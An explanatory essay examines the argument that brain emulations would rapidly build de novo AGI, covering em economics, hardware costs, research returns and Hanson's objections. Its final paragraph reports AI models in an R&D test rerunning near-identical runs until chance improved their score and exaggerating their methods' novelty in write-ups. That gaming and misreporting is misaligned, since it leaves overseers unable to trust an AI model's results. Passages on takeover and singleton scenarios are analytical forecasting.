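# The argument that emulated researchers would quickly build de novo AGI

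## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, infer how its cells connect and behave, and run the resulting model as software. If the model were close enough to the original, it would think and act as that person would. Each running copy is called an emulation, or "em", the economist Robin Hanson's term. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

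On one view, a world with brain emulations (ems) would not last long. Some ems would be copies of first-rate AI researchers, and they would continue AI research, in huge numbers and at high speed, until they built a general AI that isn't a copy of anyone's brain. That AI would then take over the work the ems had been doing. Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom developed this argument in parts between 2010 and 2014. It has some practical importance because some people hope to make AI safer by developing brain emulation first, and they need to know how much extra time this would give them.

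Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can. De novo AGI is AGI that people design or train from scratch rather than copy from a brain. Neuromorphic AI is somewhere between de novo AGI and an emulation, because it uses parts of the brain's design without reproducing any particular person. For example, an AI built around circuits copied from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would be neuromorphic even if it had nobody's memories or character. The "em era" is the period in which ems do most of the world's work, before de novo AGI replaces them.

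The argument depends on emulating a brain and designing an AGI being different engineering problems. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that emulating a brain requires good computational models of its small parts, such as the various types of neuron, but not an understanding of how thinking works. Building an AGI from scratch requires finding a design or a training method that produces intelligence. A society could therefore have ems before anyone had solved the design problem, and the ems could then work on it.

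### The argument step by step

Written out as a list, the premises are these:

1. Human researchers could eventually design a de novo AGI.
2. A faithful emulation of a researcher could do the same work as the researcher.
3. Ems can be copied and sped up, so the supply of research labour could become enormous.
4. Research labour is one of the main limits on progress towards de novo AGI.
5. Nobody stops the research.

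The conclusion is that de novo AGI would follow soon after emulation, and that the em era would be short.

"Soon" here means soon in calendar time, which can differ greatly from subjective time, the time an em experiences. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a thousand years in one calendar year, so a project that needed forty years of thinking would take about two calendar weeks if only thinking time limited it.

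The argument assumes that humans could eventually design an AGI, but how quickly emulated researchers would do so depends on how long "eventually" is. If humans would need thirty years without emulations, a thousandfold speed-up would cut that to about eleven days. If they would need ten thousand years, the same speed-up would still leave a decade. And if the problem is beyond human minds, running those minds faster will not solve it.

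To do researchers' work, ems must have the research ability of the people they emulate, including whatever lets a few people have good new ideas. They don't have to be conscious. Shulman (2010) wrote in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that an em that functions enough like a person could replace a person in almost any cognitive task, whether or not we credit it with mental states. A reader who thinks no computer could ever feel anything can therefore still accept the argument.

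The premise about research labour is the most open to doubt. Ems would presumably still have to wait for experiments to run and for factories to make chips, and each extra researcher may add less than the last. Hanson, for one, expects a longer em era. The argument's original proponents spent little time on this premise.

### How Shulman, Salamon and Bostrom made the case

Shulman's 2010 paper, the earliest of the three main sources, is mostly about "superorganisms", his name for groups of related ems whose members will accept deletion for the sake of the group's shared aims. He wrote it as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. To show why such groups would prosper, he worked through the economics of copying. An employer could save an em at its freshest and use copies of that saved state for every short task. Following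 Hanson, he argued that employers would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of renting the hardware. Economies might double every few weeks or less.

All this supports the premise that em labour would be plentiful, but Shulman never argues in the paper that the ems would use that labour to build a de novo AGI. The closest he comes is a scenario, credited to Bostrom, in which an em finds a way to raise its own intelligence, uses the gain to raise it further, and ends up imposing its values on the future. That superintelligence is still descended from a human brain, so it is not a de novo AGI.

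The plainest statement of the argument came the next year, in a short talk that Salamon gave on 4 August 2011 at AGI-11, the fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk in the ethics part of a workshop on the future of AGI. The argument takes up only a few sentences, perhaps because the organisers expected most talks there to last about ten minutes (AGI-11, *Workshops/Demos*, 2011). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, released the video and transcript and described the talk as joint work by Salamon and Shulman (MIRI, 2014).

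Salamon's talk *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* starts from the assumption that AGI would come after emulation. Her abstract refers to the "less humanlike" AGI generations that would follow emulations. It also mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI, so they evidently saw it as a stage on the way to AGI.

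In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon called WBE "not a stable state", partly because "if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design AGI faster." She said that a world that starts with emulation ends up either at AGI or "at somehow the stable cessation of research".

Salamon's "faster" means faster than unaided humans, and she put no number on it. Her phrase "not a stable state" does not mean that the state would be brief. She also called present-day business as usual unstable because, on her account, it can lead to totalitarianism, human extinction, or an intelligence explosion (a runaway growth in machine intelligence), controlled or uncontrolled. She counted those outcomes as stable because a world that reaches one stays there. Business as usual has nevertheless lasted for some time. The conclusion that an unstable state would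 be short also requires the premises about the quantity of em labour and how much that labour would speed things up.

Shulman's 2010 paper describes a mechanism that could bring about her exception, a lasting halt to research, although he was thinking of other dangers. A government could test one loyal em thoroughly and copy it billions of times to staff its police, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. These police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or regulate experiments on emulations. Mistrustful states could send joint teams of copies to inspect one another. A ban on AGI research could work in the same way, and em police could run as fast as em researchers. But the ban would be hard to keep. Bostrom observed that digital minds designing a new generation of AI might leave hardly any physical trace, and might encrypt what trace there was. Shulman also noted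 that when economies double every few weeks, a country whose rules slow its growth may soon be at another's mercy. A lasting halt is therefore possible, but it seems to require a world authority or something close to it.

Shulman (2012) returned to emulation in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, a paper for the next AGI conference. It starts from the premise that ems could create more capable successors, and that on hardware a hundred times faster they could do a development team's work a hundred times as quickly, apart from possible delays while other programs ran.

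Two passages in chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) bear on the argument. The passage that makes the stronger claim, on page 169 of the first edition, is part of a description of working life in an em economy. Bostrom wrote that enormous resources would go into making emulations run more efficiently and into developing neuromorphic and fully synthetic AI (the latter is close to his term for de novo AGI). Ems would probably do most of this research. Depending on the price of computing power, millions, billions or trillions of copies of the sharpest research minds might work around the clock, some of them orders of magnitude faster than a biological brain. He considered this good reason to think that the em era would be "brief" and that greatly superior AI would soon replace it.

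That paragraph contains the whole argument, and Bostrom endorsed it. Nearly all of it concerns inputs, such as the number of researchers, how clever they are, and how fast they work. He did not estimate how much work a de novo AGI would take, or how much faster a trillion researchers would progress than a million. He also left "brief" vague, describing a very brief interlude in sidereal time, meaning time by the outside clock, without giving a figure.

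The other passage, on page 177, does give a rough figure, and readers are more likely to remember it. In it, Bostrom asks how a world with several competing powers might come under the control of one, which he calls a singleton. One way would be a "second transition", a further technological leap after the first superhuman machines. If the first wave consisted of emulations, a second surge "might result" when the ems doing the research developed self-improving AI. A breakthrough in nanotechnology could have a similar effect. Since research might by then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, developing the new technology might take "days, hours, or minutes".

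Bostrom offered this as a possibility, to show that a project only a few days ahead of its rival could turn that lead into lasting dominance. The phrase describes how long the technology might take to develop at the pace of machine superintelligence, not how long the em era would last.

In an endnote, he also added the qualification that hardware overhang, one reason to expect the first transition to be swift, does not apply to the second. Hardware overhang is computing power already in place that could run many fast copies as soon as the software exists. He did not explain why the second transition would lack it, but presumably the ems would already have filled the spare computers. A software breakthrough could still bring a sudden gain. And because everything else would be moving faster too, a second transition that looked instantaneous from outside might look fairly gradual to the ems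 living through it.

### Two neighbouring arguments

People who expect a short em era sometimes have a different mechanism in mind, in which ems improve themselves until they become superintelligent. Salamon treated this separately in her talk. She said a brain looks much like "spaghetti code", a tangled program that nobody can safely alter, and is probably not built for piece-by-piece improvement. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and people could do the same with emulations, then copy whichever version worked. Shulman had described such experiments in 2010. Experimenters might give thousands or millions of copies of one em different kinds of training, or alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expected most alterations to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, and a few to help.

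Bostrom named both mechanisms when he wrote that machine minds might become less brain-like if someone created synthetic AI de novo or if ems departed from their human form through one modification after another. The two could reinforce each other, since an enhanced em would be a better AI researcher, but they rest on different assumptions. Enhancement requires that brains can be improved by modifying them, and it might succeed even if no ordinary human mind could ever design an AGI. The argument from emulated researchers works even if ems are only as clever as the people they copy.

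Another argument concerns what happens before any em exists. Work on emulation would produce masses of data about the brain and better models of its circuits, and Bostrom thought this had a good chance of enabling neuromorphic AI before anyone completed a full emulation. Precedents include the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that drew on neuroanatomy. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more strongly that solving everything about emulation would be very good, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. If this argument is right, there may never be an em era. The argument from emulated researchers starts with working ems and concerns what they would do next. They might build neuromorphic AI, among other things, and that too could end the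 em era.

### The condition

Every version of the argument is about what would follow if emulation were achieved, not whether emulation will arrive before de novo AGI. Salamon said that whether anyone could make emulation come first was the part she was "most uncertain about". Bostrom allowed that machine intelligence might come directly through AI, with no emulation stage.

Specialists already disagreed about how useful emulation would be. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of the participants from AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation, while nobody among the hundred most-cited authors in AI did. The survey didn't cover which technology would come first, but the gap suggests that the circle in which the argument arose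 took emulation far more seriously than the field's leading figures did.

Today, emulation looks unlikely to come before de novo AGI. AI trained from scratch has advanced very quickly, while a working human emulation remains hypothetical. The speaker in Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* considers it plausible that even brain-like AGI will arrive within decades, and long before whole brain emulation.

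## How copying and speed would multiply research labour

Suppose emulation came before de novo AGI, and a good AI researcher was among the first people emulated. The argument works only if the emulation could do the researcher's job and somebody had enough computing power to run many copies of it or to run it at high speed.

An em that could replace a researcher would have to learn, which makes it much harder to build than a brain simulation that merely runs. Most brain simulations so far copy how neurons respond to one another, but not the lasting changes in their connections. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, says that an em without those changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories, so it would make little progress in research. If engineers included learning but got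 its rules slightly wrong, the em would probably still resemble the original person, but with personality changes like those long-term drug use can cause. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

### Copies and speed

A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, but if engineers managed to emulate one, copying the emulation (em) would take only as long as copying a very large file. Shulman's post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes a project that runs an em at high speed while it learns an unfamiliar subject, then copies it many times. Bostrom thought that very few scanned brains, possibly just one, might be enough to capture most of the economic gains, because each copy could train in a different field.

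Another way to get more work from an em is to run it faster. Salamon (2011) noted that biological minds run at a fixed rate, whereas software minds can move to faster hardware as it becomes available. Bostrom added that engineers could spread an em over more processors, since a brain does much of its work in parallel.

Copies and speed compete for the same hardware. Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) assumes that a faster em needs proportionally more computing power. On that assumption, hardware that can run a thousand ems at human speed could instead run one em a thousand times faster, and either way it would supply a thousand researcher-years per calendar year. Running a million copies at a thousand times human speed would therefore take enough hardware for a billion ems at human speed.

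The choice between copying researchers and speeding them up still matters, because some work has to happen in sequence. Sandberg guessed in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk with Shulman, that 10,000 people researching something for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people researching it for ten. This favours speed, but a very fast em would have centuries of experience to remember, and Bostrom pointed out that ems would inherit some of the limits of human memory.

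With a fixed amount of hardware, copying ems and speeding them up gives a one-time increase in research output. To get more from either, the project has to buy more computers or reduce the computing power each em needs.

### Getting more out of each em

People spend much of the week asleep, tired or bored. Shulman thought that restarting an em from its freshest saved state might raise output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. Part of this gain comes from working all 168 hours of the week, which is about four 40-hour weeks. Research tasks usually take longer than an hour, and the em must first learn what they involve. Shulman's solution was to save the em again after it had learned this, then give short pieces of the job to copies of the new state. He described the benefit as something like a "one-time flat multiplier". An employer who already starts every task with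 a fresh em can't get the same gain again.

Shulman expected more from his proposed training experiments on copies, because those gains would accumulate. Trainers would keep the copies that performed best and start the next round from them. If each round improved performance by 5%, for example, fourteen rounds would roughly double it. The improvements might run out well before that, and Bostrom thought that ordinary education already shows diminishing returns. But trainers could teach copies of the same person in a thousand different ways and compare the results, which no school has been able to do with a pupil.

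Copies with shared aims might also cooperate better, which would be another one-time gain. For example, they could share unpublished results without worrying about who would get the credit. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts, trade and property rights already supply most such benefits cheaply, and that creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly. He accepted that copies of one intensively trained em would coordinate "a bit better".

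He had a more serious worry about innovation. If an employer keeps a single master version of an em and deletes its copies after brief use, whatever each copy learned on its task is lost, and there may be no easy way to merge many specialised minds into one. The employer could keep the specialists instead, but their values would gradually diverge and they would become less like a team of identical colleagues. Losing what the copies learned seems a real drawback for research, since specialised knowledge is much of what makes a researcher useful.

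### How many ems could run on the first day

All of this depends on how much computing power is available when the first em works. If there is far more than one em needs (a large hardware overhang), developers could quickly run many copies of it.

Emulation needs scanning, neural models and computing power, and the size of any overhang depends on which of them matures last. If computing power is last, the first em will need about the largest computer anyone can afford, leaving no capacity to run a second. If scanning or neural modelling is last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and many ems may be able to run as soon as that technology is ready.

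Sandberg's 2014 model estimated how many ems a million dollars would buy when emulation arrived. He ran it 100,000 times, drawing random values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the growth of computing power, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, a million dollars bought between a thousandth of an em and one em. When scanning or neuroscience was last, the most typical results were below a thousand ems, but extreme results reached billions and far beyond.

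Computing power came last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used a different historical dataset for computing power, its share fell to 32% and that of neuroscience rose to 51%. It is therefore unclear from the model whether to expect an overhang, and Sandberg described its inputs as largely his own guesses. He also left out storage because he assumed it would be adequate many years before processing power was. That assumption now looks doubtful, because Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are memory capacity and the connections between chips.

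### Ems that make ems cheaper

The number of ems could also grow after the first day without any new computers. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that creating the first emulation might take an industrial-scale park of scanning machines, but improving it would mostly be a matter of changing software. Programmers could tidy up the code, replace detailed neuron models with simpler ones that do the same job, or experiment with adding neurons to parts of the cortex. If computing power had been plentiful during development, they would have had little reason to make the code efficient, so they might later be able to greatly reduce the computing power each em needs.

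He expected progress to become harder again once programmers had removed the worst inefficiencies and tested the most promising changes. Hanson had similarly predicted in 2008 that several orders of magnitude of savings would be easy to find, after which further savings would quickly become hard to find.

Shulman wrote his 2008 post in reply to Hanson, during Hanson's debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a project reaches the point where running an em of one of its own engineers costs less than hiring a person. Ems then take over the work of making ems cheaper, and Shulman described their progress with a small model:

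rate of growth of *s* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent improving emulations. The project's hardware is *h*, which stays fixed in the short run, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Since *e* rises with *s*, better software gives the project more researchers, who improve the software further.

Suppose the project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, its hardware can run 10,000 ems at human speed, and each doubling of knowledge doubles the number of ems the hardware can run. The initial 10,000 ems alone would double the project's knowledge in a year, but the ems added along the way would shorten that to about eight months. Each later doubling would also take about eight months, so after three and a half years the same computers would be running about 320,000 ems.

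Under a less generous assumption, each doubling of the workforce takes longer than the last. If knowledge has to quadruple before the number of ems doubles, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes four and the third takes eight.

Shulman claimed that cutting the hardware substantially would slow improvement "to a crawl", while a tenfold increase would set off an immediate explosion. The equation doesn't quite support this. Hardware only multiplies the rate, so a project with ten times the hardware follows the same path ten times as fast. In the generous case, the doubling time falls from eight months to 25 days. In the other case, the doublings still slow down, taking about ten weeks, then 21, then 42. Whether growth speeds up or fades depends on how strongly efficiency responds to knowledge. If Hanson and Bostrom are right that the easy savings come first, the most likely result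 is a burst of growth that then levels off.

That burst could still be large. If the computing power needed per em could be cut by three orders of magnitude, hardware that ran 10,000 ems could run ten million. But the model is about improving emulations, and running a brain on fewer chips is a different problem from building a mind from scratch. Applying the model to de novo AGI also requires assuming that the larger workforce turns to this second problem, whose difficulty the model leaves out.

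### What an em would cost

Shulman thought that a government could give such a project enough computing power to run "many millions of copies" at once. But djbinder's memo estimates that one em on current hardware would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, or their equivalent. At the central figure of 20,000 chips and $2 per chip-hour, an em would cost $40,000 an hour. It would run at most about five times as fast as a human. The memo uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, and 1% of them could run 50 ems.

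The number of chips needed to emulate a brain depends mainly on memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and a naive simulation that updates every one of them 10,000 times a second would need hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of those updates would be unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal arrives, but it would still have to keep the state of every synapse in memory. That takes roughly 3 to 5 petabytes, or about 40,000 to 60,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

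The need to keep all the chips synchronised limits the simulation's speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. To run at five times human speed, the machine must finish each step in 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds per step, which is too short for those calculations. At a hundred times, it would have 1 microsecond, about the time one message takes to cross the network and return.

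These figures are rough, and according to the author's note, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations. Still, the figures don't look especially pessimistic. The central one already depends on engineers being able to discard many weak synapses without harm, which nobody has shown for a simulation of this kind. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that an earlier human-scale model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses needed 14,012 graphics chips. According to djbinder, that model ran at about 1/120 of real time, so five times human speed would be 600 times faster. The memo may also assume too little biological detail. It starts from about 10^19 calculations per second, while Kaj Sotala's survey of the advantages of digital minds cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 from Sandberg and Bostrom.

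Fifty ems at these speeds would not support the argument. Working around the clock at five times human speed, they would do the work of about a thousand people working 40-hour weeks, and they would cost around $17.5 billion a year. Shulman supposed that the project that built the first em might already employ thousands of people, which is more than the ems would add. For each person's worth of work, the ems would cost about 40 times what djbinder estimates a senior human worker costs.

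The picture changes if the cost falls far enough. This table extends djbinder's estimates, using the same chip price and the same 1% of the world's chips:

| Case | Chips per em | Cost per hour of running | Ems on 1% of 2027 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder's high estimate | 40,000 | $80,000 | 25 |
| djbinder's central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 | 50 |
| djbinder's low estimate | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |
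| Same price as a senior worker | 100 | $200 | 10,000 |
| A thousandth of the central estimate | 20 | $40 | 50,000 |

Even if an em cost no more than a senior worker, all the AI chips in the world in 2027 would run only a million ems at human speed. Reaching Shulman's many millions of ems would therefore require far more hardware, or ems that need much less computing power, as well as ems that are cheaper than people.

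Simpler neuron models would help, but less than the saving in computing suggests. A very simple model needs about a hundredth of the computing that the detailed one does, but the number of chips depends on memory, so the saving would mostly make ems faster. Even at a hundred times human speed, an hour of an em's work would cost $400, twice the human wage. Different hardware might also raise the speed limit. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes chips that keep their memory beside the processors, which cuts delays by orders of magnitude, and reports that another specialised machine has run a small cortical circuit at 20 times real time. Such speeds remain hard to reach in large simulations.

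Distillation could save much more. Engineers would train a smaller neural network to imitate all or part of the emulation, then run the network instead. djbinder cites an estimate that matching the brain's cognitive work would take about a thousandth of the computing needed for the biological simulation. If distillation achieved that full saving and memory shrank in proportion, it would produce the last row of the table. But djbinder doubts that distillation would preserve the way a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months, which a researcher needs. Collecting the training data might also require running the expensive original emulation for years of subjective time.

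Cheaper hardware would help even if the software never improved. In djbinder's central estimate, running an em costs 200 times a senior worker's wage. That gap would close in eleven to twelve years if computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, the version of Moore's law that Bostrom used, although he warned that the trend might have ended by then. The estimate is based on 2027 chips, but djbinder expects human emulation to be decades away, so the first ems would run on whatever chips exist at that time.

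## How much faster AI research would go, and how long the em era would last

Even if ems were cheap enough to employ in huge numbers, the em era would be short only if their labour greatly sped up AI research. Hanson (2016) doubts that it would. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which copies of about a thousand highly productive people do most of the work. They typically run at 1,000 times human speed and earn little more than the cost of their hardware. The economy doubles every few weeks. De novo AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so employers still need em labour for some time.

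### Ten doublings

Critics told Hanson that de novo AGI would follow ems within hours, and he replied on his blog. He estimated that a typical subfield of AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries is about twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubled every month.

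He counted in doublings because he thinks economies grow mainly through innovation. If ems speed up innovation equally in every field, AGI arrives sooner, but the economy still doubles ten times first. He also expected ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling. Over the ten months those doublings take, ems would therefore experience at least 1,000 subjective years, plenty of time for cultures and institutions to change.

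The em era would still be short in calendar time. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that it "may only last a year or two". *The Age of Em* gives the same figure, extrapolating from the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how much would happen before de novo AGI arrived, but not clearly about the era's calendar length, which Bostrom called "brief".

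Hanson didn't write his argument as a formula, but this reconstruction captures it:

calendar length = *n* × *t* × *k* ÷ *a*

Here *n* is the number of economic doublings left before de novo AGI, at today's ratio of growth to innovation, and *t* is the time each doubling takes. *k* is the number of economic doublings per step of innovation, which is 1 today. Hanson thought *k* might rise to 2, because an em economy can also grow by making more ems. *a* is how much AI research speeds up relative to other innovation.

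| Case | *n* | *t* | *k* | *a* | Calendar length | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's basic case | 10 | 1 month | 1 | 1 | 10 months | 830 years |
| Half of growth comes from making more ems | 10 | 1 month | 2 | 1 | 20 months | 1,700 years |
| AI research gains twice as much speed as other innovation | 10 | 1 month | 1 | 2 | 5 months | 420 years |
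| AI research gains 100 times as much | 10 | 1 month | 1 | 100 | 3 days | 8 years |
| The same, but the economy grows no faster than today | 10 | 15 years | 1 | 100 | 18 months | 1,500 years |
| De novo AGI is one doubling away when ems arrive | 1 | 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 month | 83 years |

(Hanson's 1,000 years are slightly more than the table's 830 because a century per month requires a speed of about 1,200.)

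Hanson put *a* below 2. He accepted that AI researchers could learn something by inspecting and experimenting on emulated brains, but he compared this to learning to program by reading other people's tangled code. He also expected computer hardware to improve more slowly than other technology, which would hold AI back.

His main reason was that employers could use fast ems in any field that doesn't depend heavily on physical processes, not just in AI research. Fields that depend moderately on physical processes could spend more to compensate. This is a good objection to assuming that only AI research would speed up. But his estimate that the em economy would double every few weeks comes partly from how long factories take to reproduce their own mass. If factories limit how fast the economy grows, while AI research needs mostly thought and existing computers, *a* could be well above 2.

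### How far away de novo AGI would be

Scott Alexander, who reviewed *The Age of Em* on his blog Slate Star Codex, objected to Hanson's estimate of how slowly AI was progressing. According to Peter McCluskey's *AGI Timelines* (2016), Alexander complained that Hanson had rejected a survey that used validated methods in favour of informal surveys that suited his views. Hanson defended his approach by saying that he wanted an outside view, so he asked experts how far their own subfields had come. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's description of an em world. They disagreed about how likely that world was and how good it would be, and Hanson claimed less expertise on both questions.

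McCluskey questioned Hanson's use of the median subfield's rate of progress. The median makes sense if AGI needs success in many subfields, but less sense if one successful approach can make the others obsolete, as neural networks were already doing to genetic algorithms. McCluskey also expected ems to be more intelligent than today's researchers, and thought this alone could plausibly more than double the rate of AI progress. Given Hanson's assumptions about ems, he thought there was about a 15% chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing.

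Developments in the decade since have supported McCluskey's view of the subfields. Neural networks have taken over much of AI, and the estimate of two to four centuries now looks far too long. If ems somehow arrived tomorrow, *n* would probably be much smaller than ten, and the em era would be short even if ems gave AI research no special advantage.

Hanson later argued that other AI might not displace ems all at once. Once ems existed, brain software and other software could run on the same hardware, so neither would have a hardware advantage. Mental work is also very varied, and he expected brains to remain better at some of it for a long time. He called it "crazy" to expect one team to find a few key insights and quickly build a system better than everything else at almost all mental tasks. He had earlier put the chance that his book would be a useful guide at 5% or more, and he raised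 that estimate to 80%.

The em era could be short even with coexistence on these terms. Hanson thought his scenario would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they arrived, but in that case they would not be doing most of the world's work. His argument also relies on AI improving through the slow accumulation of many specialised tools, which is less convincing now that one general-purpose model can do many kinds of work.

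### Returns to more researchers

The most extreme version of the argument that Hanson attacked involves a million ems, each 100 times as good as an average AI researcher and running at a million times human speed. If the world previously had a thousand average researchers, research effort would rise by a factor of 10^11, and 300 years of progress would take about a tenth of a second.

Hanson replied that research has diminishing returns. Where people have measured how progress depends on the number of researchers, he wrote, it looks more like a square root, so four times as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Even then, a 10^11-fold increase would speed up research about 316,000 times, and 300 years of work would take a little over eight hours. If the square root applied only to the number and quality of researchers, and their speed counted in full, the work would take about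 30 seconds.

The calculation shows that diminishing returns of this kind can't by themselves produce a long em era, though a square-root rule isn't reliable over eleven orders of magnitude. Hanson's objection about cost is a stronger argument against the extreme case. A million ems at a million times human speed would need about as much hardware as a trillion at human speed, and all the AI chips of 2027 could run only a million at human speed, even if an em cost no more than a senior worker. Unless ems also become cheaper to run, growing from a million to a trillion takes about twenty doublings. The whole em era has half that many doublings in Hanson's basic case, and the same number if half of growth comes from making more ems.

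A less extreme workforce could still make the era very short. With square-root returns, 10,000 times as much labour would make AI research go 100 times as fast. If the field started with a thousand researchers, that would take ten million ems at human speed, or ten thousand at 1,000 times human speed. An economy that could already run a million ems would need a little over three more doublings to run ten million. It would also have to devote all of them to AI research, and *a* would reach 100 only if other fields didn't speed up too.

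Hanson had other reasons to expect less from research labour. He thought people overrate star researchers, because some of a star's success is luck that a copy working on another problem wouldn't share. An employer could partly correct for this by trying copies of many researchers on the new problem and keeping those that did well. He also argued that most innovation happens outside formal research, and that countries that spend more on research don't grow much faster. The comparison between countries seems weak evidence, since a country can benefit from research done elsewhere.

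Alexander complained that Hanson's evidence on research spending came from a single paper on government-funded agricultural research. McCluskey pointed out that Hanson also cited a study of total research spending in 30 countries. That study found that more research produced more innovation, but found no evidence of constant returns.

### Waiting for experiments

Researchers also need to test their ideas, and running an em faster doesn't speed up a test on another computer. For an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-day training run lasts about 27 subjective years.

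Suppose a project involves 90 days of thinking and one ten-day run. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about two hours, but the run still takes ten days, so the whole project goes only about ten times faster. Speeding up the ems further would hardly help.

If the researchers could get their answer from a shorter, 22-hour run, the project would finish a hundred times sooner than it would at human speed. They would have plenty of time to work out how to shorten their tests. In the 27 years that one long run takes, a team could plan the next one in detail, reanalyse every earlier result and try out ideas on small models.

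Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that much progress in algorithms may depend on methods that only work at large scale. If so, small tests and careful planning could not entirely replace large training runs. Ems would also compete with experiments for computers, since each early em might occupy thousands of chips that could otherwise be used to test its ideas.

### Evidence from AI systems that do AI research

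AI systems that can be copied and can do some AI research now exist, though they are not brain emulations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much they speed up work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

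Doubling the pace of AI progress probably requires much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure. AI progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raised Cotra's rough estimate to ten times the labour.

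She compared this to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside. Ems would actually be in this position, running at perhaps 1,000 times human speed. Under the same square-root assumption, with no extra computing for experiments, a thousandfold increase in labour would make algorithms improve about 32 times as fast at first. If progress towards AGI sped up by that much and other innovation didn't, Hanson's ten months would shrink to nine or ten days.

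*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a similar model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its computing for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for that expansion cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If he is right, the doubling at Anthropic is weaker evidence for what extra labour could do on its own, and em researchers would need many more computers for experiments to get the full benefit of their speed.

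Davidson is more impressed by the doubling. He thinks it rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing would cancel the benefit of more labour, because on his account only labour had started growing faster. Tadepalli's argument casts doubt on that assumption, and Davidson thinks computing could plausibly become a serious constraint later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects fully automated AI research to go two to three times as fast as today. A relative speed-up of that size would shorten the ten months in Hanson's basic case to between three and five.

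The same AI systems do much worse when they have to find a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent human method they had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of those gains after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't match it, so coming up with ideas wasn't the only difficulty.

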